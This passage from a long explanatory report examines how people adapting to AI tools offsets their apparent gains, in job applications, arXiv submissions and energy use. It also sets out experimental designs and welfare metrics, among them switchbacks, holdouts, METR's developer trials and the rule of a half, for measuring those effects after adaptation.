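To estimate the wider damage, Galdin and Silbert used a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers lose almost nothing, because they pay less for the weaker workers. On the real platform, the average winning bid also fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but the jobs and the applicants had changed too.

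Cui, Dias and Ye looked for such effects on the same platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, updated November 2026). They analysed 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the AI tool, so they could compare people with and without access before and after the tool launched.

Access to the tool made letters fit the job better and raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, although the second result is fragile. Across the platform, the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply weakened by 52%. The link between replies and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, strengthened by 22%, which may favour established freelancers over newcomers. Total interviews, hires, completed jobs and wages showed no sign of change. If freelancers with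 the tool got more replies and the total didn't rise, other applicants probably got fewer.

Wages did not change, which conflicts with the simulated 5% fall. One likely reason is that the simulation removes all the information in letters, while real employers still gave them some weight. The observed period also ended only five months after the tool's launch. For now, there is good evidence that letters became less useful to employers, but not that worse workers got the jobs.

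Another study of job applications found no clear gain even for the person using AI. According to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances*, letters written with AI scored higher but did not bring more interview invitations. Weaker applicants' letters improved the most, which made candidates harder to tell apart.

### More papers at arXiv

Scientific papers also compete for attention, and AI has made them quicker to write. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before journal review, and its moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

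On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have slowed their growth. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with the 3% or so we would expect at the pace of the previous two years. But one month is too little to judge by, since submissions may vary with the academic calendar.

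Such a limit affects only people who want to submit more than two papers a month. It does little about a much larger number of researchers who each submit one more paper a year than they used to. If the limit counts only the person who submits a paper, co-authors may be able to take turns submitting.

Unlike an extra job application, an extra paper can be useful in itself. Some of the growth must be real research that would otherwise have taken longer or never appeared. Some would have come without AI, and some consists of results that authors might once have combined into a single paper. The totals don't separate these, but they do show that moderators had far more to check, so at least part of the time that authors saved became extra work for moderators.

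### Rebound in energy use

Energy use may also rebound when AI makes work cheaper, but this has only been explored in scenarios, not measured. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, a figure often central to debates about AI and energy. It doesn't show how much of that use was a response to cheaper or better AI. It also leaves out how using AI raises or lowers energy use in factories, trucks and offices.

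He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, tried to estimate this second part for the United States. Their formula for the change in a sector's energy use is

Δ*E* = *αE*[(1 − *η*)(1 + *ε*) − 1] + *E*<sub>new</sub>

where *E* is the energy that AI could affect and *α* is how far the sector has adopted AI. *η* is the share of energy saved per unit of output, *ε* is the growth in activity that lower costs cause, and *E*<sub>new</sub> is the energy used by entirely new services. If AI saves 10% per delivery and firms make 5% more deliveries, energy use falls by 5.5% instead of 10%, an offset share of 0.45. If deliveries rise by more than about 11%, energy use goes up.

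| Sector, at full adoption of AI (scenario) | Change in yearly energy use (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −64 |
| Industry | +366 |
| Commercial transport | +328 |
| Total | +633 |

The estimated total ranges from about 150 to 1,200 terawatt-hours, including fuel as well as electricity. A more cautious use of existing research on rebound roughly halves the central estimate.

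The results depend heavily on how much activity the scenario assumes AI will add. He and colleagues say no AI-specific estimates of rebound exist for these sectors, so they draw on research on other technologies. At the midpoints of their assumptions, activity affected by AI grows by about 12% in commercial buildings, 58% in industry and 72% in transport. With such large increases, energy use in industry and transport is almost certain to rise. The scenario shows that rebound could matter more than data centres, but provides only weak evidence that it will.

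Few researchers have examined these wider effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental impact published by the end of 2024. Only 11% considered system-wide effects such as rebound. Of the studies of a single use of AI, 92% were positive overall, compared with 53% of those that looked at system-wide effects. The gap may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, since many papers about single uses present a tool designed to save energy. But we would also expect a gap if studies that hold behaviour fixed miss part of the offset.

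### Which gains lasted and who got them

Of the gains that lasted, the saving in email time has the best support, though only over six months and while few colleagues had the same tool. The Danish evidence suggests that the working week got hardly any shorter, because people who saved time mostly filled it with other work. The saved time may still have been useful, since it may have gone into better work or jobs that nobody had got round to, as well as into checking the AI.

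Some of the gains clearly shifted work to other people or created new work for them. Teachers had to deal with students' use of AI, employers had to sort through more applications, and arXiv's moderators had to check more papers. On the freelance platform, AI may have helped individual applicants, but the number of people hired did not visibly increase.

Real extra output is the hardest result to establish. Some is very likely, since Danish workers took on new tasks, employees at the technology company revived old projects, and researchers posted more papers. But the Copilot trial found no clear rise in completed documents. Nor does a list of tasks or a count of papers show how much of the additional work was worth doing.

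## How to measure an effect after people have adapted

An employer can't learn from the Copilot trial how much time the assistant will save in three years, once every employee has a licence. Researchers have developed several kinds of test that come closer to measuring this, mainly to study advertising, job markets and online platforms, but each kind can't detect some effects.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses adaptation

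Most A/B tests are too short to measure an effect after people have adapted. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) explains that many run for days or weeks because firms want quick results. Firms often call a test "long-run" once it reaches statistical significance, even if customers are still changing their habits. On the music service Pandora, listeners' response to extra ads over 21 months was about three times as large as a one-month test would have measured.

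A longer test can still mislead if it treats only a few people. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives the example of a college subsidy. A small trial leaves graduates' wages unchanged, so the subsidy makes college more worthwhile for the people who get it. If everyone gets it, there are more graduates, their wage advantage shrinks, and fewer people enrol than the trial implied. The paper cites an analysis by the economist James Heckman and colleagues in which ignoring this effect on wages made the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

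The treated and untreated groups may also affect each other, which statisticians call *interference*. If a city raises the toll for a few drivers, some of them stay at home, and drivers who still pay the old toll fill some of the freed road space. Comparing the two groups makes the higher toll look more effective than it would be if everyone paid it.

The earlier help desk model shows how large these errors can be. The optimizer cuts the wait from 20 minutes to 16 if customers keep their habits, but only to 17.8 if each minute saved attracts five more queries an hour. Suppose the company first tries a new system on a random 5% of customers.

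| How the company runs the test | Gain in the test (minutes) | Gain after full rollout (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, separate line for test customers, two weeks | 4 | 2.2 |
| Optimizer, separate line for a year, with extra staff to keep the wait at 16 minutes | about 4 | 2.2 |
| Optimizer, one line for everyone | 0 | 2.2 |
| A system that only moves test customers up the line | 4.2 | 0 |

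In the two-week test, customers don't have time to change their habits, but in the year-long test they do, and they send six queries an hour instead of five. The company can handle the extra query by borrowing staff from the main line, but after a full rollout there is no other line to borrow from.

When everyone shares one line, the optimizer saves a little staff time and shortens the wait by about 12 seconds for both groups, so comparing them shows no difference. The system in the last row helps test customers only by making others wait longer, so the benefit disappears once everyone has it. Because a test can understate or overstate the effect, a company can't correct its results by taking off a standard percentage.

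### How British road evaluations hid induced traffic

Following a project for years doesn't help if evaluators compare it with the wrong thing. After SACTRA called for better monitoring in 1994, England's roads agency, now National Highways, began a programme to evaluate every major scheme opened since 2002. According to Goodwin, it published a summary about every two years without naming the schemes. The summaries gave the number of schemes that showed signs of induced traffic, but not the amount. A large and growing majority of schemes showed none.

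The evaluators had looked for induced traffic by comparing actual traffic with the forecast. Suppose planners forecast 20% growth, assuming no induced traffic. Ordinary growth is only 8%, and the new road attracts another 10%. The total, 18%, is below the forecast, so the evaluators find no sign of induced traffic even though it accounts for more than half of the growth.

National traffic forecasts were too high throughout this period, so the method was likely to miss induced traffic repeatedly. Many later forecasts could already include some induced traffic, which made the comparison even less informative. Officials had wanted to correct for forecasting errors when the forecasts were too low, but Goodwin found no similar correction once they were too high.

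Critics pointed this out in 2006 and again in 2017. For the 2017 report, Lynn Sloman and colleagues compared improved roads with similar, unimproved roads in the same region, and found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. National Highways did not respond, but after 2019 it stopped publishing summaries that said most schemes showed no signs of induced traffic. In 2024 it in effect adopted the critics' method, and it now attributes any traffic growth above regional and national trends to the scheme.

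Goodwin found at least one evaluation that used the new method, for two stretches of the M1 motorway. The evaluation lowered their value-for-money ratings from "high" to "low" and "medium", mainly because drivers had not saved the expected time. The data end in 2022, so they are heavily affected by the pandemic, and the evaluation doesn't calculate how much delay the induced traffic caused. Goodwin wants National Highways to recalculate the results for all its past schemes.

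The new comparison can still count diverted traffic as new, or miss new trips that also use the comparison roads. These errors are usually easier to investigate than errors in a forecast of the whole country's traffic.

A company can underestimate how many queries an AI help desk attracts if it compares the number that arrive with its forecast. If its business plan predicted 150 queries an hour and 119 arrive, it may conclude that the shorter wait attracted nobody. But if 100 would have arrived without the new system, the shorter wait attracted 19 extra queries an hour.

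### Randomising regions or blocks of time

One way to deal with interference is to randomise whole groups that have little contact with each other. If each of a company's regional help desks has its own staff and customers, the company could give the optimizer to half of the desks, chosen at random. The extra queries then lengthen the wait at the desks that attracted them, so the test measures that delay as well.

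Economists have used this approach with remote villages. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues randomised food subsidies by village and found that the subsidies could change local market prices (cited in Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021, *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*). A trial that randomised households within each village would have missed the price change, because subsidised and unsubsidised households buy in the same market.

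The main drawback is that there are few groups to compare. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has a sample of only 100 if it randomises by country. In a well-connected market there may be no separate groups. For example, freelancers around the world apply for the same coding jobs, so splitting them by country would not isolate them.

A company with only one queue or market can instead switch the new system on and off for everyone at random times, which is called a *switchback*. Gwern did this on his essay website from January to October 2017 to test whether ads drove readers away. He randomised two-day blocks with and without ads, because a reader who dislikes the ads may also stop sending others to the site. After correcting a flaw in the randomisation, he estimated that ads reduced his traffic by 9.7%. He had calculated beforehand that he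 could accept a loss of about 3%.

Switchbacks work badly when habits change slowly. Suppose the help desk uses the optimizer on half of all days, and customers decide whether to call based on the average wait over the past few months. They send about 105 queries an hour whether the optimizer is on or off. The wait is 16.8 minutes on days with it and 21.1 on days without it, so the optimizer appears to save 4.2 minutes, but permanent use would save only 2.2. Blocks of several months would reduce this error, but the company would then have only a few blocks to compare in a year. Gwern's blocks had a similar limitation, since a reader who gave up on the site because of the ads would also be absent on days without ads.

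### Varying the share of people treated

Evaluators can also treat different proportions of people in different places. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study a French programme that paid private firms to help unemployed graduates find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and offered the help to that share of eligible job seekers, chosen at random. The study included nearly 30,000 people, according to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*.

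After eight months, people who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. An ordinary trial would have made only this comparison, and the programme would have looked like a success. But people without the offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas where nobody got it. Most of the apparent gain seems to have come from jobs that people without the offer would otherwise have got. J-PAL reports that in the most competitive job markets their loss was 7.7 points. After a year, people who had been offered help no longer had an advantage over others in the same area.

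The estimates aren't precise. Taken literally, they imply that offering help to half the job seekers in an area made the group as a whole 0.85 points less likely to find a stable job. But the 2.1-point loss is only weakly significant, so the programme may have done no harm. Crépon and colleagues also expected the loss to grow with the share of people treated but could not detect this, perhaps because there were too few areas at each level. They also had no data on older or less educated workers, who may have lost jobs to the graduates as well.

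The design would suit AI tools that help people compete, such as the cover-letter writer on Freelancer.com. It would also suit an email assistant, if some firms gave the assistant to a quarter of their staff and others gave it to everyone. If email traffic rose in the firms where everyone had it, the measured time saving per person would be smaller there.

Simulations can vary the share more easily, as Cornacchia and colleagues did with navigation apps. They warn that comparing drivers with and without the app understates its effect because both groups use the same roads. Such a comparison at a single adoption rate could also have missed the reversal they found in Rome at high adoption.

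### Predicting the equilibrium from small changes

If a company can't separate its users into groups, it can try to calculate the equilibrium effect from small individual changes. Wager and Xu show how a platform such as a ride-sharing company could do this with its payments to drivers. Each driver *i* gets

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p* + *ζε*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p* is the normal payment, *ζ* is a small amount and *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 or −1 at random. The raises and cuts roughly cancel out, so the total number of drivers on the road hardly changes. Comparing the two groups shows how strongly drivers respond to pay when everything else stays the same. The platform then uses a model of its market to work out what would happen if everyone's pay rose. More drivers would share the same customers, so each would get fewer rides, and some would stop driving.

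The method works because drivers affect each other only through the total number available. At the help desk, customers affect each other through the wait. The company could make randomly chosen customers wait half a minute less and others half a minute more. If the customers with the shorter wait sent 5% more queries than the others, each minute saved would attract about five queries per 100. According to the company's records, each extra query an hour adds 0.16 minutes to everyone's wait when the optimizer is in use. The company could therefore calculate the offset share as 0.16 × 5 / (1 + 0.16 × 5), or 0.44, without a full rollout.

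*Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) studies a similar queue, in which customers see the price and the congestion before deciding whether to join. Small random price differences between individual customers, combined with a model of the queue, worked as well as a switchback analysed in the same way.

Munro and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary trials in markets. They divide a treatment's effect into two parts. The *direct effect*, which a standard trial measures, is the difference between treated and untreated people at current prices. The *indirect effect* comes from the price changes caused by the treatment. To estimate the indirect effect, they add small random price changes to the trial and see how supply, demand and outcomes respond. The sum of the two effects approximates the effect of treating everyone instead of nobody.

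These papers offer proofs and simulations, but no case in which a company used the method and then checked its prediction against a full rollout. Munro and colleagues also use data from a cash-transfer experiment in Mexico, but only to work out who should get the transfers. The method also depends on the model, so if customers copy their friends as well as responding to the wait, a model that includes only the wait will give the wrong answer.

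Users may also not notice a small change, such as a half-minute difference in a 20-minute wait. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* warns that people can take a long time to notice subtle changes in the number of ads. A large improvement may also attract people who had never considered the service, and testing a small change won't reveal them.

### Long holdouts and Google's advertising experiments

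A company can also keep a random group of users on the old system for years. According to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a *holdout* group that gets none of the changes, to measure their combined effect over time. Facebook has kept about 0.5% of its users in such a group since 2013, and Collis used nine years of data from the group to study how users fare without ads.

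A holdout gives people time to adapt but doesn't remove interference. If Freelancer.com had kept 1% of its users from using the letter-writing tool, those users would have had to compete with everyone else's polished letters. The tool would have looked valuable even if it only moved jobs from one applicant to another. The experiment would have measured how users with the tool did when nearly everyone had it, but not how users would have done if nobody had it.

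Google found a way to separate what users learn from the immediate effect of a change. People who see many poor ads start to ignore them, which Google calls *ads blindness*, and people who see good ones click more, which it calls *sightedness*. This learned effect usually takes weeks to appear, according to internal slides that Google (2023) had to disclose in a US court case. By then, seasonal changes and other updates to the system can easily hide it.

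*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the solution. Both groups first use the old system, so that researchers can check that they behave alike. One group then gets the new system for about three months. Finally, both groups use the same system again, so any difference between them in this period must come from what they learned earlier.

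This design gives an answer only at the end. Google therefore also drew a new group each day from a large pool of people on the old system and gave them the new system for that day only. The long-term group saw the same ads that day, so any difference in clicks between the two groups came from the long-term group's longer experience with the new system.

In principle, this provides both figures needed for an offset share. Suppose a page with more ads gets 10% more clicks than the old page from people who see it for one day. People who have had it for three months click 12% less than those one-day users. Their clicks are therefore 1.10 × 0.88 times the old page's, or about 3% lower, and the offset share is about 1.3. An A/B test that lasted only a few days would have led the company to add the ads.

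Google tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of its ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. One learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. Hymel and colleagues estimated a curve of the same shape for drivers, but Google's users adapted over months instead of years.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that whether people learned to ignore ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. They measured an ad's quality by its relevance and by how good the linked page was. They then built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from early measurements.

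Google used the results in two major decisions. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, and conclude that "more ads equals more money" is wrong in the long run.

This is among the best evidence that a company can measure adaptation and act on it, but it is Google's own account and gives no revenue figures. The experiments identified people by cookies, small files that let a site recognise a browser, so anyone who deleted their cookies dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because a bias in who keeps their cookies shouldn't depend on the quality of the ads. They had less success predicting how people react to changes in page design.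 The experiments also couldn't show how advertisers would respond, since both groups saw ads from the same advertisers.

LinkedIn has used the same approach to decide how many ads to put in its feed, and an employer could adapt it for an AI assistant. If both groups work without the assistant for a week, any difference in output shows how the experienced group's unassisted performance has changed. If both groups then work with it, the difference also includes what the experienced group has learned about using it. The week without it is useful only if people are willing to take part.

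### When people won't work without AI

METR ran into this problem with software developers. In its first experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Surprisingly, tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that this time AI cut the returning developers' time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures unreliable and is changing the design.

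Many developers had become so used to AI that they didn't want to do half of their work without it, and some refused to join METR's experiment. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

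An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on three tasks out of ten and 5% on the other seven. If all ten tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 21.5%. But if developers submit only the seven tasks they don't mind doing without AI, the experiment will show a saving of 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate this effect from the data. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the estimated speed-up was about 20%, compared with an overall estimate of about 6%. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures show, but describes them as very weak evidence of how much larger.

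Developers also failed to finish some of the tasks they had submitted. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. Others produced code of different quality with and without AI. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

METR is considering several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks may not resemble their real work. METR could also ban AI for some developers entirely instead of task by task, but the keenest users would then be even less likely to join, and the comparison would be less precise.

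### Why a trial can overstate the gain

METR's missing tasks probably make AI look less useful than it is, but lost skill can make it look more useful. One developer compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If developers have become slower at working without AI, comparing their current results with and without it will overstate their gain over how they worked before AI.

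Suppose a worker finished 10 tasks a day before she had AI. After a year of using it, she finishes 12 with it and only 8 without it. An experiment that switched the AI on and off at that point would measure a 50% gain, although she is only 20% more productive than before she had it. Two of the four extra tasks only make up for skill she lost because of the AI.

Comparing her with a colleague who never used AI avoids that error, but the colleague may have changed too. People learn from their coworkers, and a worker who relies on AI may have less to teach. If the colleague now finishes nine tasks a day instead of ten, the trial shows a gain of 33%, which is still too high.

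Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Tommaso Bondi and Gentry Johnson argue that skill loss and learning spillovers lead standard studies, including randomised trials and studies that follow workers over time, to overstate AI's net effect on productivity. The result is theoretical, and the size of the bias depends on how quickly people lose skill and how much they learn from each other. Neither skill loss nor learning from others has time to matter much in a trial that lasts an hour.

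Short trials can also miss gradual changes in workers' expertise. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, divide AI's effect on productivity into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that grows with the worker's expertise. If using AI erodes expertise, the second part shrinks over time. A trial with people who learned their job before AI existed may show a larger gain than the same people will get in five years, or than new recruits will ever get.

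### A procedure for a new AI service

An organisation that is about to introduce an AI service could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before launch, test how well staff work without AI, and survey people who could use the service but don't. It will be hard to reconstruct either figure a year later.

2. Decide what to randomise. If people share a queue, a market or a road, randomise whole regions or long blocks of time. If one person's use hardly affects anyone else, randomise individuals.

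3. Run a short A/B test to find faults and estimate the fixed-behaviour effect. When people share a queue, give the test group its own line with a proportionate share of the staff.

4. Introduce the service in some regions before others, in random order and for different shares of users. Leave a few regions without it for as long as possible, and compare the others with them over the same months. A forecast is no substitute for these regions.

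5. Each day, let a few randomly chosen people who are still on the old system use the new one for that day only. Comparing them with long-term users shows how much users' own habits have changed.

6. Every few months, give staff a fixed set of tasks to do without AI, in paid working time, so that they can't choose only the easy ones. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) recommends repeated tests of this kind. It also recommends recording how often the AI is unavailable or fails, since that is when people need their own skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, proposes linking the results to records of how each person uses AI, with their consent, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

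7. Keep measuring until the difference between regions stops changing, and then calculate the offset share with its margin of error. For a change in clicks this may take three months, while people who move house or retrain because of the service may take years. If the organisation has to decide sooner, it can use small random changes to predict where use will settle, and check the prediction against the regions that got the service first.

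## Which metrics still mean something after people adapt

A company could follow all these steps and find that its help desk's wait has returned almost to its old level. One manager might say that this hardly matters, because more customers are calling and they wouldn't call if it weren't worth the wait. Another might reply that each extra caller makes the others wait longer. People have had the same argument about new roads for decades, and both sides can be right. To find out which effect is larger, we need to measure what the service is worth to its users.

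### User benefit and the rule of a half

*User benefit*, which economists call consumer surplus, is how much more money and time people would be willing to spend on a service than they actually do. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), part of Britain's official guidance on appraising transport projects, gives the example of someone who would make a trip only if it took 20 minutes or less. If the trip takes 15 minutes, the traveller's benefit is 5 minutes. If a new road cuts the trip to 12 minutes, the benefit grows by 3 minutes.

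When trips get cheaper or faster, people also make new ones. The guidance values the whole change with a formula known as the *rule of a half*:

change in user benefit = ½ × (*T*<sub>0</sub> + *T*<sub>1</sub>) × (*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>)

*T* is the number of trips and *P* is the cost of each, including time, before (0) and after (1) the improvement. Trips that people already made count for the full saving, and new trips count for half of it. Goodwin points out that the half is not arbitrary. Someone who almost made the trip before gains nearly the full saving, while someone who only just finds it worthwhile now gains almost nothing. If demand rises in a straight line as the cost falls, the average gain is half the saving.

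The help desk's customers behave this way in the earlier model. The optimizer first cuts the wait from 20 minutes to 16, but the wait rises again to about 17.8 minutes as queries increase from 100 an hour to 111.

| Effect on customers, per hour of operation | Minutes of waiting |
|---|---|
| Saving if only the original 100 queries kept coming (100 × 4) | +400 |
| Loss to those 100 queries from added congestion (100 × 1.78) | −178 |
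| Gain from the new queries (½ × 11.1 × 2.22) | +12 |
| User benefit that remains | about 235 |

Both managers are partly right. The new callers benefit, but they make the original callers lose about 14 times as much as the new callers gain. Customers as a group are still better off than before the optimizer. The offset share is 0.41 for user benefit and 0.44 for the wait, so in this case the wait is a reasonable guide to user benefit.

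The wait can be a poor guide if the company starts to charge. With the earlier fee, which customers dislike as much as four minutes of waiting, the wait would keep its whole improvement, but customers would be no better off than before because the fee would cancel out the benefit of the shorter wait. From 100 queries an hour, the company would collect fees worth 400 minutes, more than the 235 minutes of benefit under free use. Whether customers benefit from that money depends on how the company uses it.

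### When new use costs more than it is worth

SACTRA, the committee that persuaded the British government to take induced traffic seriously again, made the same comparison for roads in 1994. It weighed the benefit to the new traffic against the delay that this traffic causes. According to Goodwin, its analysis indicated that the delay usually far outweighed the benefit. The new traffic causes no delay only if neither the new road nor the surrounding network is ever congested during the appraisal period, which he says is rare. He would also count the extra traffic's harm to health and the environment.

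Because of the rectangle, a forecast that leaves out a little induced traffic can be badly wrong about a road's value. At the help desk, 11% more queries remove 41% of the benefit. SACTRA, quoted by the Canadian transport research institute VTPI, warned that omitting "even a small amount of induced traffic" could lead planners to overestimate a road's value. The transport secretary acknowledged part of the problem in December 1994. He said that the number of congested areas had grown, and with it the number of cases where a road scheme might bring costs as well as benefits (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1994).

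Could new use remove the benefit entirely? The help-desk model gives the following answers as demand becomes more sensitive to the wait.

| Extra queries per minute saved | Gain to the original queries (minutes per hour) | Gain to new queries (minutes per hour) | User benefit (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 5 | 222 | 12 | 235 |
| 20 | 95 | 9 | 104 |
| 100 | 24 | 3 | 26 |

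The benefit shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because people differ in how much they want to travel. SACTRA had treated zero as a limiting case, in which a new road fills at once and traffic moves as slowly as before. Goodwin, who helped write the 1994 report, now calls this a theoretical error and apologises for it. For the benefit to be exactly zero, a crowd of drivers would all have to stay at home if the trip took slightly longer than a certain time, and all set out if it took slightly less. These drivers would be no better off travelling than staying at home.

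This is a good argument that the remaining benefit isn't exactly zero, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large. In the last row of the table, only about 7% of the original benefit is left, which may be worth less than the optimizer costs. Goodwin also accepts that the benefit can be zero or negative when an improvement damages an alternative. In the earlier example of commuters who leave the train for a wider road, everyone's trip gets six minutes longer.

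### Services with room to spare

When a service isn't congestible, the rectangle disappears and new use only adds to the benefit. Suppose the company expands the help desk until it can answer 120 queries an hour with a 16-minute wait. Each hour, customers save 400 minutes on the original queries and gain another 40 from the 20 new ones, so the offset share for user benefit is −0.1. They gain about 205 minutes an hour more than they did with the congested desk. The expansion is worthwhile if it costs less than customers would pay to avoid that much waiting.

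Ignoring new use here would make the service look worse than it is. Bonsall and Mackie made this point in 1989 about road appraisals that assumed people would keep making the same trips. Without congestion, such appraisals undervalue a road because they leave out the benefit to new traffic. *Treatment of Induced Traffic*, a note for transport planners, warns that leaving out new traffic can cause errors in either direction.

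Growing use is therefore a better sign for a chatbot with spare servers than for a help desk with scarce staff, as long as users correctly judge what the service is worth to them.

### Where the rule of a half breaks down

The rule can be inaccurate for AI services for several reasons, all of which the Department for Transport warns about in its own field. It works best for small changes in cost because it assumes that demand follows a straight line, which is rarely true over a wide range. Suppose a contract draft that cost $200 now costs $1, and a firm orders 1,000 a year instead of 10. By the rule, the firm gains about $100,500 a year. If demand instead rises by the same percentage each time the price falls by 1%, the gain is only about $7,600, because the firm would have bought nearly all the new drafts only at a very low price. For large changes, the department advises estimating demand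 at several prices in between, which reduces the error.

The formula fails completely for a new kind of service, such as a town's first tram or a person's first tutor that answers at 3 a.m., because there is no earlier cost to compare with. The evaluator then has to estimate directly what people would pay for the service.

The rule also leaves out losses that users don't notice. Official appraisals assume that people driving outside work think about fuel but not tyre wear, so planners must count it separately. AI users may overlook skill loss in the same way. A student who asks a chatbot for every answer probably considers the time it saves but not the mathematics they fail to learn. Their willingness to use it would then overstate the benefit, and the evaluator would have to subtract the lost learning.

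### Speed or access

The wait at a help desk and the time a trip takes are both measures of speed. Some transport researchers think speed is the wrong thing to measure, because people use faster transport to reach more places. *The Myth of Travel Time Saving* (Metz, 2008) gives the best-known version of this argument. Time savings made up about 80% of the benefits given a money value in British appraisals of major road schemes, and the government had spent around £100 billion on roads in 20 years. Yet the average person in Britain travelled for 385 hours a year, or just over an hour a day. That figure had changed little in 30 years, while the average distance travelled had risen by 60%.

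The number of trips per person had also stayed fairly constant, so people were making longer trips to the same kinds of place. Metz concludes that travel time savings are real but temporary and have no long-run value. The lasting benefit is access, meaning the range of jobs, shops and people someone can reach in the time they are willing to travel.

The national figures fit this account but don't establish how much roads contributed. Car ownership more than doubled in the same period, and someone who switches from bus to car can travel farther without any new road. Travel time might also have risen without the new roads. Metz replies that road spending varied between £3.5 billion and £6.4 billion a year without any matching change in travel time. This is weak evidence, since one year's spending adds little to a country's roads. Travel diaries kept before and after a new road opened would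 be better evidence. Saving five minutes on each leg of a commute would be about a tenth of average travel time, which a well-designed survey could detect, but Metz found no study that had tried.

Defenders of the usual method can accept this account of behaviour and still measure speed. If drivers choose to spend a ten-minute saving on reaching a better shop, that shop must be worth at least ten minutes to them, so time savings would give a cautious estimate of the benefit. Metz replies that people may enjoy some travel for its own sake, so part of a longer trip's value may have nothing to do with the shop. Metz also argues that longer trips cause more accidents and emissions than a calculation based on unchanged trips would include. The second reply seems stronger, because it concerns harm to other people, which drivers' own choices don't reveal.

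Most transport economists have not adopted Metz's view. *Valuing transport investments based on travel time savings* (Mackie, Batley and Worsley, 2018) grants that he makes some good points but calls many of his key arguments "unsound". *A comment on ‘The Myth of Travel Time Saving’* (Lyons, 2008) welcomed his challenge to orthodox thinking. In *Travel Behaviour Reconsidered in an Era of Decarbonisation* (2024), Metz describes his critique as largely a single-handed effort, though he says many transport planners want major reform.

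Official research is nevertheless beginning to include access. *Welfare Appraisal under Land Use Change* (Nellthorp, Batley and colleagues, 2025), written for the Department for Transport, proposes an extended rule of a half that also counts changes in what people find at their destination. Suppose a road saves four minutes per trip, and new shops at the far end are worth another three minutes to each visitor. If trips rise from 100 to 120, the standard rule gives 440 minutes of benefit, and the extended rule adds 330. The method still needs testing, and there are no standard values for how attractive a destination is.

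An AI help desk could measure access by the share of people with a problem who get it solved. That share can rise even if the wait returns to its old level. Counting queries wouldn't be enough, because one person may ask the same question three times. Each increase in access also tends to be worth less than the last. In Metz's example, Britain's competition authority thought shoppers had enough choice with three supermarkets within 15 minutes' drive, so it considered a third worth intervening for but not a fourth. The office worker who asks for five drafts may likewise get little from the fifth.

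### Comparing metrics for AI services

Adaptation can distort all the common measures of an AI service, but in different ways. A second measure can often expose the distortion.

| Metric | How adaptation can mislead | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | It stays low while people take on more tasks or spend time checking the AI | Total hours, including checking and corrections |
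| Total hours | They stay the same if people fill the saved time with useful work | Output of known quality |
| Output | People produce more work of little value | Blind ratings of quality, and the time others spend reading or reviewing it |
| Engagement | Users steer the system, and the system learns to provoke reactions | What users say they want to see |
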